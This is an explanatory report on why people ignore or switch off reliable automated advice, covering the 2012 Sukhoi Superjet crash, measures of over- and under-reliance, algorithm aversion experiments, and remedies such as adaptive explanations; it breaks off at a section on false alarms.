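# Undertrust and disuse of reliable automated advice, and the costs of blocking AI output that can still be trusted

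## What is disuse, and how does it differ from justified caution?

Automated advice is a recommendation, prediction, warning or answer that a machine gives to a person who then makes the decision. Examples include a cockpit alarm, a chatbot's answer and a suggested diagnosis on a doctor's screen. People sometimes ignore such advice, or switch off the system that produces it, when following it would have given a better result. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this disuse. They call the opposite failure, following wrong advice, misuse or overreliance. Measures against one of these failures can make the other worse.

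A crash in Indonesia shows how dangerous disuse can be. On 9 May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet, a Russian regional airliner, left Jakarta on a demonstration flight with 45 people on board. According to the National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012), the crew descended to 6,000 feet in cloudy weather, with charts that gave little information about the nearby mountains. Thirty-eight seconds before impact, the terrain warning system sounded "Terrain ahead, pull up", and then "Avoid terrain" six times. Ten seconds after the first warning, the captain switched the system off and said "may be ... data base". The aircraft hit a ridge of Mount Salak, killing everyone on board. Investigators recreated the last minutes in a simulator and found that the crew could have cleared the ridge if they had acted within 24 seconds of the first warning, so they still had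 about 14 seconds when the captain switched the system off.

Lacagnina (2013), in *Circle of Confusion*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, notes that the pilot had been lead test pilot when the Superjet's collision avoidance system, including its terrain warnings, went through certification. He also had some reason to doubt the warning. Two minutes earlier, he had shown a guest in the cockpit the terrain display while the aircraft was pointing towards the Java Sea. The screen probably showed no high ground, and the guest remarked that the area was flat. Deciding whether switching off the warning was disuse or a reasonable judgement that turned out badly requires a few definitions and a little arithmetic.

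### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, the standard review of the subject, define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. Lee and See link the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

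People may also rely on a system without trusting it much. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments by Raees and Papangelis (2026), notes that they sometimes have to, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted AI advice despite their reservations. In a recent experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated with their tendency to follow its recommendations at r = 0.425, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in what they did. A survey in which staff say they have confidence in a tool is therefore weak evidence that they follow its advice.

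Undertrust is trust lower than the system's reliability warrants. It is one cause of disuse, though a busy person can also neglect a tool she trusts. Advice is reliable if, for the kind of case at hand, it is right often enough that following it leads to better decisions than the person would make without it. A system that is right 75% of the time is therefore reliable for a beginner who is right 60% of the time, but not for a specialist who is right 90% of the time.

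### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The terms use, misuse, disuse and abuse come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Use is the operator's voluntary decision to turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor a system badly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it, which can lead those people to misuse or disuse the automation.

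Lee and See give real cases of each. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds the case of lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented.

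"Underutilization" implies that there is a right amount of use but does not specify it. A later book chapter, *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), treats use as a choice between an automated and a manual way of doing a job. Operators choose badly when, for example, they do not notice that both are available or misjudge the value of each. On this view, disuse means ignoring, overriding or switching off automation that would have improved the result. If the manual way was better, switching off the automation was a good decision.

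### Matching trust to capability

Lee and See graph a person's trust in a system on the vertical axis and the system's capability on the horizontal axis. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and may lead to misuse. Distrust, which this report calls undertrust, lies below it and may lead to disuse. Calibrated trust in a bad system is low, so a campaign to increase trust in a tool is an improvement only if people start out trusting it less than its capability warrants.

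A person's trust can roughly match a system's capability on average and still be poorly placed. Lee and See describe two ways this can happen, using the terms resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. Someone with high functional specificity may rely on a translation program for menus but check every line of a contract, while someone with low specificity trusts it equally for both. Low specificity can lead someone to abandon the whole system after one bad experience with one function.

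### Counting the outcomes

Experiments need something they can count. The simplest scheme crosses the quality of the advice with what the person did about it:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct override |

The under-reliance rate is the share of correct advice that people rejected, and the over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that they accepted. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. If the user rejects its advice in 12 of those 80, under-reliance is 15%. If she follows it in 9 of the 20 cases where it is wrong, over-reliance is 45%. The two rates have different denominators, and a single figure for how often users followed the AI conflates them.

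A worse problem is that agreeing with advice is different from relying on it. Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, an AI does so 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and the user never looks at the AI's advice. She and the AI are both right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases and both wrong in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so they agree in 74%. An observer who sees only final answers would conclude that she follows the AI about three times in four. Using the table above, the observer would calculate an under-reliance rate of 20% and an over-reliance rate of 20%, even though she never relied on the AI.

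The remedy is to ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, and again afterwards. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this. Researchers can then compute the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer after seeing the advice. For numerical estimates, they can compute the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first answer. Someone who first guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half. Ibrahim and colleagues describe both measures as improvements on counting acceptances, but neither shows whether the person was right to change their answer.

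To distinguish disuse from justified caution, most recent work uses two measures by Schemmer and colleagues (2023). They cover only cases where either the person's initial answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) takes the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the final answer was right.
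- Relative self-reliance (RSR) takes the cases where the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

A user who never looks at the advice scores 0 on the first measure, RAIR, and 1 on the second, while a user who always copies the AI scores 1 and 0. The Superjet's cockpit recording includes something like a first answer from the captain. Nineteen seconds before the first warning, he told his co-pilot to request a descent to 1,600 feet. The advice was to climb, and he did not change his mind, so the case counts against him on RAIR.

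The two scores need to be kept separate because they can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared ways of explaining an AI's predictions. Explanations that showed examples raised RAIR by between 0.3% and 32.9% relative to explanations that listed the important features, but lowered RSR by between 1.0% and 24.6% relative to no explanation. Both intervals are wide and nearly touch zero, so the directions are better established than the sizes. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes the opposite effect for cognitive forcing, meaning interface steps that make people think before they accept an answer, which reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

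A better total also doesn't mean that people have learned to tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with advice based on several kinds of data, adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, participants corrected it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more, which helps when the AI is mostly right.

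It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a cockpit or a hospital. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI.

### When overriding is the right decision

*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI, makes the point that one cannot judge reliance without knowing how accurate the person and the machine each are. The example above shows why. The user and the AI disagree in two situations. Either the user is wrong and the AI right, with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, or the user is right and the AI wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Together these make up 0.26 of all cases. Given a disagreement, then, the AI is right with probability

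0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%.

A user who knows only her own track record and the system's should follow the system's advice when they disagree. If she always does, she will be right 90% of the time instead of 80%.

But she often knows more than that. Suppose that on this particular case she is 95% sure, and that when she is 95% sure she is in fact right 95% of the time. Now the probability that she is wrong and the AI right is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the probability that she is right and the AI wrong is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The AI is right with probability

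0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%,

and she should override it. The break-even point is where her confidence equals the AI's accuracy, here 90%. Operators seem to apply a rough version of this rule already: Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, cite a finding by Lee and Moray that operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. The rule is sound, and disuse enters when one of the two quantities is off, through too low an opinion of the machine or too high an opinion of oneself.

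About a third of the overrides she makes at 95% confidence will reject advice that was right, and an experimenter will score each of those as under-reliance, even though overriding was the best decision available to her. An under-reliance rate of zero is therefore not a good target, and a single rejected piece of good advice does not prove that anyone behaved badly. Repeatedly overriding the machine on a kind of case where it has the better record does suggest disuse.

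The calculation depends on its assumptions. If the user and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, a disagreement is stronger evidence that the AI is right. If both are wrong on 5% of cases instead of 2%, for example, the 69% rises to 75%. The AI's 90% has to hold for the kind of case in question, and an average over easy cases may overstate its accuracy on a hard one. The user's 95% also has to be accurate, which is hard to achieve.

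It also treats the two possible errors as equally bad, which they were not in the Superjet. A needless climb would have spoiled a few minutes of a sales flight. Even if the captain had been 95% sure, with good reason, that the database was wrong, a one-in-twenty chance that there was a mountain ahead was ample reason to pull up first and check the database afterwards. So ignoring the warning was disuse, even though he doubted the data. If acting on a false warning were the worse mistake, the same degree of doubt could justify ignoring the warning.

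### Is some distrust healthy?

Peters and Visser argue that disuse and overtrust need different remedies, so aiming for the right amount of trust is not enough. Raising trust, they reason, helps against disuse because it makes people more willing to rely on a system. Lowering trust does not help in the same way against overtrust, because people then need to be able to spot reasons not to rely on a particular output. The most influential definition of trust, by Mayer and colleagues, leaves that ability out. It describes a willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor the other party. Peters and Visser therefore propose treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so that a user can have plenty of both, and they cite research on trust between people that finds the two to be distinct. An explanation that exposes a system's faulty reasoning would then count as a success,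 although it lowers trust.

The practical advice is sensible, since a user who relies on a system while looking for its mistakes is in a better position than one who only relies on it. It is less clear that this advice needs a second dimension, because Lee and See's concepts of resolution and specificity already allow for high trust in one output and low trust in the next. The proposal is also conceptual, and its benefit for AI is an assumption. Some evidence even points away from the idea that wary people make the best monitors. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for the other participants. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.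 One surprising result can't settle the question, but it suggests that general suspicion is different from skill at catching errors, and that only the skill is worth developing.

### Who can cause disuse

People other than the recipient can also reject advice. A manager can switch a system off, and a designer or a regulator can withhold its output so that users never see it. Mount Salak is an example of this too. Jakarta's air traffic controllers had their own system for warning of aircraft that flew too low, but Lacagnina reports that its audible alarm was disabled and that its data did not include the terrain around the mountain. The controller, who was handling fourteen aircraft, therefore received no warning.

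An organisation that doubts some of a system's output can withhold it with a blanket block or a selective block. A blanket block withholds everything the system produces, or everything in a broad area, while a selective block withholds only the outputs judged doubtful. The system may also decline to advise on a case, usually telling the user so, which is called abstention. Coverage is the share of cases on which users see an output. Suppose a hospital learns that its program for reading chest X-rays may be unreliable on children, who make up a tenth of its patients. A selective block on the children's images leaves coverage at 90%, while a blanket block reduces it to zero and also withholds the advice on adults, which was not in doubt.

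Neither kind of block is disuse by definition. As with a single user, the test is whether the withheld advice would have improved the decisions, and the answer depends on error rates and costs that differ from case to case. A user who overrides good advice can find out later that it was good, but an organisation that blocks a system has no rejected advice to check unless someone keeps the system running in the background and records what it would have advised.

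The captain's decision was a small example of a blanket block. He doubted the terrain database, but the buttons he pressed silenced the spoken warnings and also cleared the navigation displays. In the investigators' simulator, those displays had been showing a solid red patch of terrain one to three nautical miles away.

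## Why do people stop using automation that works, and what brings them back?

The Superjet's captain doubted one warning for a reason specific to that flight, but most disuse has more ordinary causes. People see a machine make a mistake, think they can do better themselves, find its advice too much work to check, or worry about how it will look if they follow it and things go wrong. They also learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms. Researchers have tried remedies for most of these causes, and several get people to use the machine more. But people also use a machine more when they follow it blindly, so a better test of a remedy is whether they accept more of the right advice without also accepting more of the wrong advice. Few studies report both figures.

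### Seeing the machine make a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster, and paid them according to the accuracy of the one they chose. The algorithm was more accurate, but participants who had watched it make forecasts beforehand had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, and they call the resulting reluctance algorithm aversion.

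People may stop using automation that works partly because they have high expectations of it. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an experiment in which people were about to search 200 photographs for a camouflaged soldier. Half expected help from a computer program and half from a previous participant. The experimenters warned both groups that their helper was not perfect. On average, people predicted about 14 errors from the program and 46 from the person. A program that made 25 errors would therefore disappoint them, though the same result from a person would be a pleasant surprise. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that newer research contradicts the older evidence that people expect machines to be perfect, so how common such expectations are is in dispute.

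*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, in which many firms did not use algorithms for forecasting and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that when people could change an algorithm's forecasts a little, more of them chose to use it, and their forecasts improved.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test on a new task and added a second possible remedy. Their 280 participants used the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bikes a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. Average demand was 190 bikes, and participants knew that the model's average error was 80. Before making 20 predictions, one group had to choose between submitting the model's numbers unchanged and working without it. Only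 51.1% chose the model, and the group's average error was 128.3 bikes. In a second group, people who chose the model could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. There, 73.9% chose it, and the group's average error was 109.5 bikes. A third group always saw the model's predictions and could change them freely, and its average error was 100.0 bikes.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the improvement came from having fewer people work without the model. If the model was off by about 80 bikes in these rounds, as advertised, the people who refused it in the first group must have been off by about 179. If those who refused it in the second group did equally badly, the people who took the adjustable model were off by about 85, so their changes did little harm.

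The freedom to make changes was less valuable in itself. Of the 165 people in the second and third groups who could both see and change the model's predictions, at most 67 did better than the model. A limit of 50 bikes restricts how much someone can worsen a good prediction, but it also stops them from fully correcting one that is 200 bikes out. Bohlen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Sele and Chugunova on putting a human in the loop, with the less encouraging result "Increasing uptake, but decreasing accuracy" in its title. Limited control is therefore a good remedy where the machine is usually better than the person and its errors are modest, but it does not teach people to tell good predictions from bad ones.

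The second remedy was transparency. Half the participants saw graphs of how the model used each input, such as temperature or time of day. Among participants who had to choose, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. Average errors were also slightly lower with the graphs (108.8 against 115.9), but Bohlen's team estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably. Participants saw the graphs once, before they knew they would have to choose. Explaining each prediction might have had a larger effect.

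### Confidence in one's own judgement

Lee and Moray found that operators leave automation off when they trust it less than they trust themselves. They studied people running a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. As Dzindolet and colleagues describe the experiments, participants worked two hours a day for three days and could run each of three subsystems by hand or automatically. One subsystem failed from time to time. Participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even after a failure. Some preferred manual control and others automatic. Earlier theory had predicted that trust would drop sharply after each failure and then recover slowly, and that people would change how they ran the plant as their trust changed.

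The subsystem failed under manual control too, so a failure gave participants no reason to think they would do better by hand. This result is therefore compatible with the finding that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. The differences between individuals also matter for remedies, because the same intervention may reach someone who already relies on the machine too much. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) offers one way to tell people apart, a decision tree that classifies them, with 70% accuracy, by how their trust changes over time.

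Misplaced self-confidence was more striking in the soldier photograph experiment. In one version, participants saw each photograph for three quarters of a second, decided whether it contained a soldier, and only then saw the program's answer. After about 200 photographs, some of them learned how many errors they and the program had made. Participants then chose whether their own answers or the program's would count on ten random photographs, where each correct answer earned a 50-cent cafeteria coupon. Even among those who knew that the program had done far better, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, the program had made half as many errors as the participants, and 67% still chose to ignore it.

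The money at stake was small, though. If a student was wrong on 20% of the photographs and the program on 10%, she could expect to lose one 50-cent coupon over ten photographs by choosing to be paid for her own performance. Some students said they preferred this, and one wrote that it "seems more 'fair' to me". Others trusted the program less than themselves, a reason that 23% of participants gave in one of the experiments.

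These two explanations call for different remedies. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* distinguishes three kinds of error. Operators make a recognition error when they don't notice they have a choice, an appraisal error when they misjudge the options, and an action error when they know which option is better but pick the worse one. Telling people the score can correct an appraisal error, but it has no obvious effect on a student who believes the score and would still prefer to earn her own coupons.

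Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce later found that disuse fell somewhat when participants received feedback on the program's better performance after each photograph, at the end, or both. Participants in these experiments chose between using all of the program's answers and using none, so the results cannot show whether feedback made people better at spotting the program's mistakes.

Changing the order had a larger effect, but in the wrong direction. When participants saw the program's answer before giving their own, they erred on 27% of the photographs that the program got wrong and on 13% of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that showing the advice first replaces disuse with misuse. The comparison is loose, because one experiment counted errors on each photograph and the other counted a single choice at the end. Still, the error rates were similar whether the program was right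 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, which is worrying because people who weighed the advice sensibly would have relied on the 90% program much more than on the 60% one.

### How trust moves as reliability changes

A system can improve after people have stopped trusting it. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested whether trust adjusts as a system's reliability changes. Participants judged the dominant colour in a series of images, with a recommendation from an automated system for each one. The system's reliability fell from 100% to 50% over 300 trials for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for another.

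Trust started high in the first group and fell as the system became less reliable. It also fell in the second group, even though the system was becoming more reliable. In a second experiment, the system's reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust rose too. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to regain trust in a system that was unreliable when they first used it, and advise against introducing a system before it is reliable enough.

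The participants who lost trust in the system early on were right to do so, because a system that picks the correct one of two colours half the time is no better than guessing. But they kept that opinion after it stopped being true. However, they may have behaved better than their trust ratings suggest. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, a follow-up study, raises the possibility that people's dependence on the system followed its reliability even where their stated trust did not.

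The sensible course for an organisation is to test a new system in the background and release it when it is good enough. If the organisation has already released a bad version, improving it without telling users is unlikely to win them back.

### Learning to read a machine's confidence

Many AI systems display a confidence score with each answer, which could help people decide whether to trust each answer instead of trusting or distrusting the whole system. The scores are often wrong, and usually too high. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked whether people can learn to correct for these errors.

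Their 200 participants watched an animation of coloured dots for one second. They then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after each of 50 trials whether they had judged it correctly. The researchers gave different groups different kinds of score:

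| Confidence score | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

An ideal observer would have reached 97%. With scores that were too high, participants accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first. By the end they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. With standard scores, acceptance of right answers rose from 72% to 90%, while acceptance of wrong answers fell from 48% to 18%. A good remedy should produce both changes, and most other studies of disuse have no result this clear.

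Li and Steyvers model the learning with a simple equation. If *c* is the confidence on the screen and *v* is the probability that the person gives to the AI being right, then

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* · log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is how strongly she responds to the score. On average, participants began with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so they read a score of 50% as a 65% chance of being right and a score of 75% as about an 80% chance. For the AI with inflated scores, a score of 75% meant about an even chance of being right.

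After each trial, the person compares *v* with what happened, where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then *b* changes by α(*g* − *v*), where α is a learning rate, and *w* changes by a second learning rate times (*g* − *v*) · log(*c* / (1 − *c*)). If both learning rates are 0.2 and the AI is wrong on an answer with a score of 75%, baseline trust *b* drops from 0.60 to 0.44 and *w* from 0.69 to 0.52. The person then gives the next answer with a score of 75% a 73% chance of being right, instead of 80%. A few more such errors bring the person's estimate close to the truth. In the fitted model, the learning rates differ between people and depend on whether the AI was right or wrong.

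Learning was much harder when the confidence scores were reversed. In that group, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. These participants had stopped treating high confidence as a sign of accuracy, but had not worked out that it now indicated error.

The conditions made learning unusually easy. Participants learned the correct answer within seconds, whereas a doctor may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never hear how a patient fared. They also had no opinion to defend, since nobody could have counted the dots. The students who relied on themselves instead of the program did have opinions, and a confidence score might not have changed their minds.

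### The effort of checking advice

If checking advice takes as long as doing the task, the advice saves no time, and a busy person has good reason to ignore it. For example, radiologists disengaged from their AI tools in two of the three departments that Lebovitz and colleagues studied.

Effort can also lead people to rely too much on automation. Dzindolet and colleagues point to monitoring experiments by Parasuraman and others in which people over-relied on an automated task only if they had two other tasks to do by hand. A person short of time can skip either the advice or the check on it, and the choice may depend on how the work is set up. Dzindolet's team argue that if switching between manual and automatic takes effort, people tend to stay with whichever they started with. They then disuse the automation if they started with manual and misuse it if they started with automatic.

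One remedy is to make the advice easier to check. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared two levels of transparency. With the higher level, people took a quarter less time on the decisions they got right and rated their workload at 53.0 instead of 57.6, but their trust did not change. Better automation raised trust from 2.30 to 3.14 on the study's scale. So a clearer display may help people who ignore advice because they are busy, but do little for those who distrust it.

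### Regret, blame and colleagues

A person who follows a machine and is wrong may have to explain herself to a manager or a client. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis and can get help from a senior analyst or an AI tool. The employee sees which of the two her colleagues or her manager use, then either does the same or goes against it. In every version, the client is disappointed with the report. Participants rated the employee's regret on a five-point scale.

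Regret was highest, at about 4.3, when the employee used AI although others at the firm asked an analyst. It was about 3.9 when she and the others all used AI, and between 3.1 and 3.4 when she asked the analyst, whatever the others did. In a regression that controlled for age, sex and education, using AI added 0.89 points of regret and going against the norm added 0.25. An AI-friendly norm roughly halved the regret added by using AI, from 1.14 points to 0.62. Whether the norm came from colleagues or a manager made no significant difference.

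Earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu found a stronger effect, with people preferring the algorithm once it was the norm. Kornowicz's team found only a weaker aversion. Their participants all read about a failure and did not choose between AI and an analyst, so the experiment measured regret after the event, not willingness to use AI. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that such regret keeps people from using AI in the first place.

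Blame may explain some of the difference. Participants tended to blame technology less than they blamed people, so an employee who relied on bad advice kept more of the blame if it came from technology than if it came from an analyst. Kornowicz and colleagues also cite studies in which patients trusted doctors who used computer-aided diagnosis less than doctors who consulted a colleague or decided alone. If so, a doctor can have a selfish reason to ignore advice that would help her patient. This is still disuse from the patient's side, and making the advice more accurate would not remove the doctor's reason to ignore it.

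Managers could respond by using AI openly themselves, or by making clear that nobody will get in trouble for following a good system when it happens to be wrong. The second is safer, because if people copy others regardless of a system's accuracy, open use would spread a bad system as easily as a good one. In one study that Kornowicz's team cite, seeing others use an AI increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was.

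### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to correct both disuse and overreliance in the same person. Their system gives the user reasons to believe the advice at moments when her trust is low, and reasons to doubt it when her trust is high.

The experiments had two kinds of participant. Lay people with a degree answered science questions with two options each, and were right 67% of the time without help. Doctors chose between four diagnoses for synthetic patients, and were right 74% of the time. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's prediction and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time, except in one version of the science task, where it was overconfident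 and right only 64% of the time.

People's trust at the end of one problem predicted their behavior on the next one well. When they disagreed with the AI, the correlation between their trust and their tendency to switch to its answer was between 0.80 and 0.95, calculated across levels of trust. Doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

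The 68% looks less alarming once one compares the doctors with the AI. They were right slightly more often than it was. In cases where only one of the two was right, it was the AI with probability

(0.26 × 0.71) / (0.26 × 0.71 + 0.74 × 0.29) ≈ 46%.

A doctor who knew only these averages would do best to keep her own answer. But the doctors also saw the AI's confidence score, which was accurate in this task. By the same calculation, the AI had a 76% chance of being the one that was right when its confidence was 90%, and a 30% chance when it was 55%. The doctors should have used that score to decide whose answer to accept, rather than their general trust or distrust of the AI.

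The first remedy was a supporting explanation of three or four sentences, shown only when trust was 4 or lower. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the explanations, and participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering, to encourage them to read. In these low-trust moments, under-reliance fell by 13–31% across the tasks and the accuracy of final decisions improved by 10–19%. The sum of under-reliance and over-reliance fell by 9–38%, so people may have accepted somewhat more wrong advice, but that increase was smaller than the increase in right advice they accepted.

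Showing the same explanations all the time worked much less well. It lowered the doctors' accuracy, and in one version of the science task it increased under-reliance among people with low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that participants saw too many persuasive explanations of wrong answers and stopped believing any of them.

When trust was above 8, the system gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Over-reliance fell by 10–23%, the sum of the two rates fell by 19–36%, and accuracy improved by 8–20%. Using both kinds of explanation with the same person gave better overall results than using either alone. A forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance at high trust, but showing a ten-second message at low trust that the AI was thinking had no such benefit. The message was also untrue, because the AI did no extra thinking.

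The method also worked with a real language model. Sixty people answered science questions with help from LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and half of them were given the adaptive explanations. Under-reliance at low trust was 44.4% with the explanations and 65.1% without them, over-reliance at high trust was 42.4% compared with 56.4%, and accuracy across low-trust and high-trust moments was 67.8% compared with 58.4%. This comes close to passing the test for a good remedy, but the two reliance rates come from different moments, so they don't show how often people with low trust accepted a wrong answer after reading an argument for it.

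There were also only 20 doctors in each condition. The system relied on people reporting their trust after every problem, and attempts to infer trust from the record of right and wrong answers did poorly, with a correlation of about 0.5 at best. Few workplaces reveal the right answer straight after each decision. A hospital could occasionally ask its doctors to rate their trust, but the more basic problem is that the method reacts to high or low trust whether or not the trust is deserved. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be harmless if the AI is much better than the user. A system that is right 98% of the time should probably not give arguments against its own advice whenever a user trusts it.

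### Is aversion to algorithms general?

Many people trust machines readily. Logg and colleagues called the preference for algorithmic over human judgement algorithm appreciation, and Kornowicz and colleagues associate it with tasks that seem objective or numerical. The type of task can't fully explain this preference, because forecasting is numerical and Dietvorst's participants still turned away from the algorithm. What people have seen of the algorithm's performance seems to matter more. Before they had seen the machine make mistakes, people about to search for soldiers expected much more of the program than of a person, and participants in the dot task gave the AI more credit than its scores warranted.

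*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against a general aversion. In five experiments, the researchers gave 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI, and the researchers had picked questions that this AI nearly always got wrong.

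In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with access to it 6%. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. The AI reduced declining just as much when its answer appeared automatically. Across the pooled groups with no money at stake, people without the AI answered correctly 27.5% of the time, and people with it 9.2%. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI rated theirs at 75.9 out of 100 on average, and people without it 29.6.

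These participants may have been reasonable to follow the AI's advice. Someone who is 30% confident in her own answer should follow any adviser she believes is right more than 30% of the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues describe nothing in the procedure that would have shown people the AI was failing. Lee and Moray's operators made the same comparison between themselves and the machine, but these participants reached the opposite result because their self-confidence was so low. Still, people with the AI attempted more questions but gave fewer correct answers in total, so some of them must have swapped a right answer for a wrong one.

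The experiments are poor evidence of how often people are misled in practice, because the AI was a weak model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose the questions to make it fail. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often answered all but the hardest one correctly. But the results do rule out the idea that people generally resist advice from machines. A campaign to raise trust in AI would have made these participants worse off.

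Money made people more careful. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for declining to answer. In the two where people could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it less often, for example on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3. In all three, money raised the share of questions that people with the AI answered correctly, from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. They still declined to answer far less often than people without the AI.

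Because the AI was almost always wrong, any reason to ignore it was bound to help. The same 10 cents might also have led people to ignore an AI that was right. Dzindolet and colleagues expected that people with a great deal to lose would similarly put more effort into a task and hand less of it to a machine. They thought that in combat, disuse might be a bigger problem than misuse, and they mention interviews with Gulf War soldiers who had turned off their automated systems.

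## How do false alarms lead people to ignore true ones?

False alarms differ from most other causes of disuse because designers choose, within limits, how many a system produces. Parasuraman and Riley argue that designers often choose badly because they don't consider how rare the event is. When an event is rare, most alarms are false even with an excellent detector, and people may respond late or stop responding. It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory, partly because ignoring an alarm is sometimes the right decision.

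### Why most alarms for rare events are false

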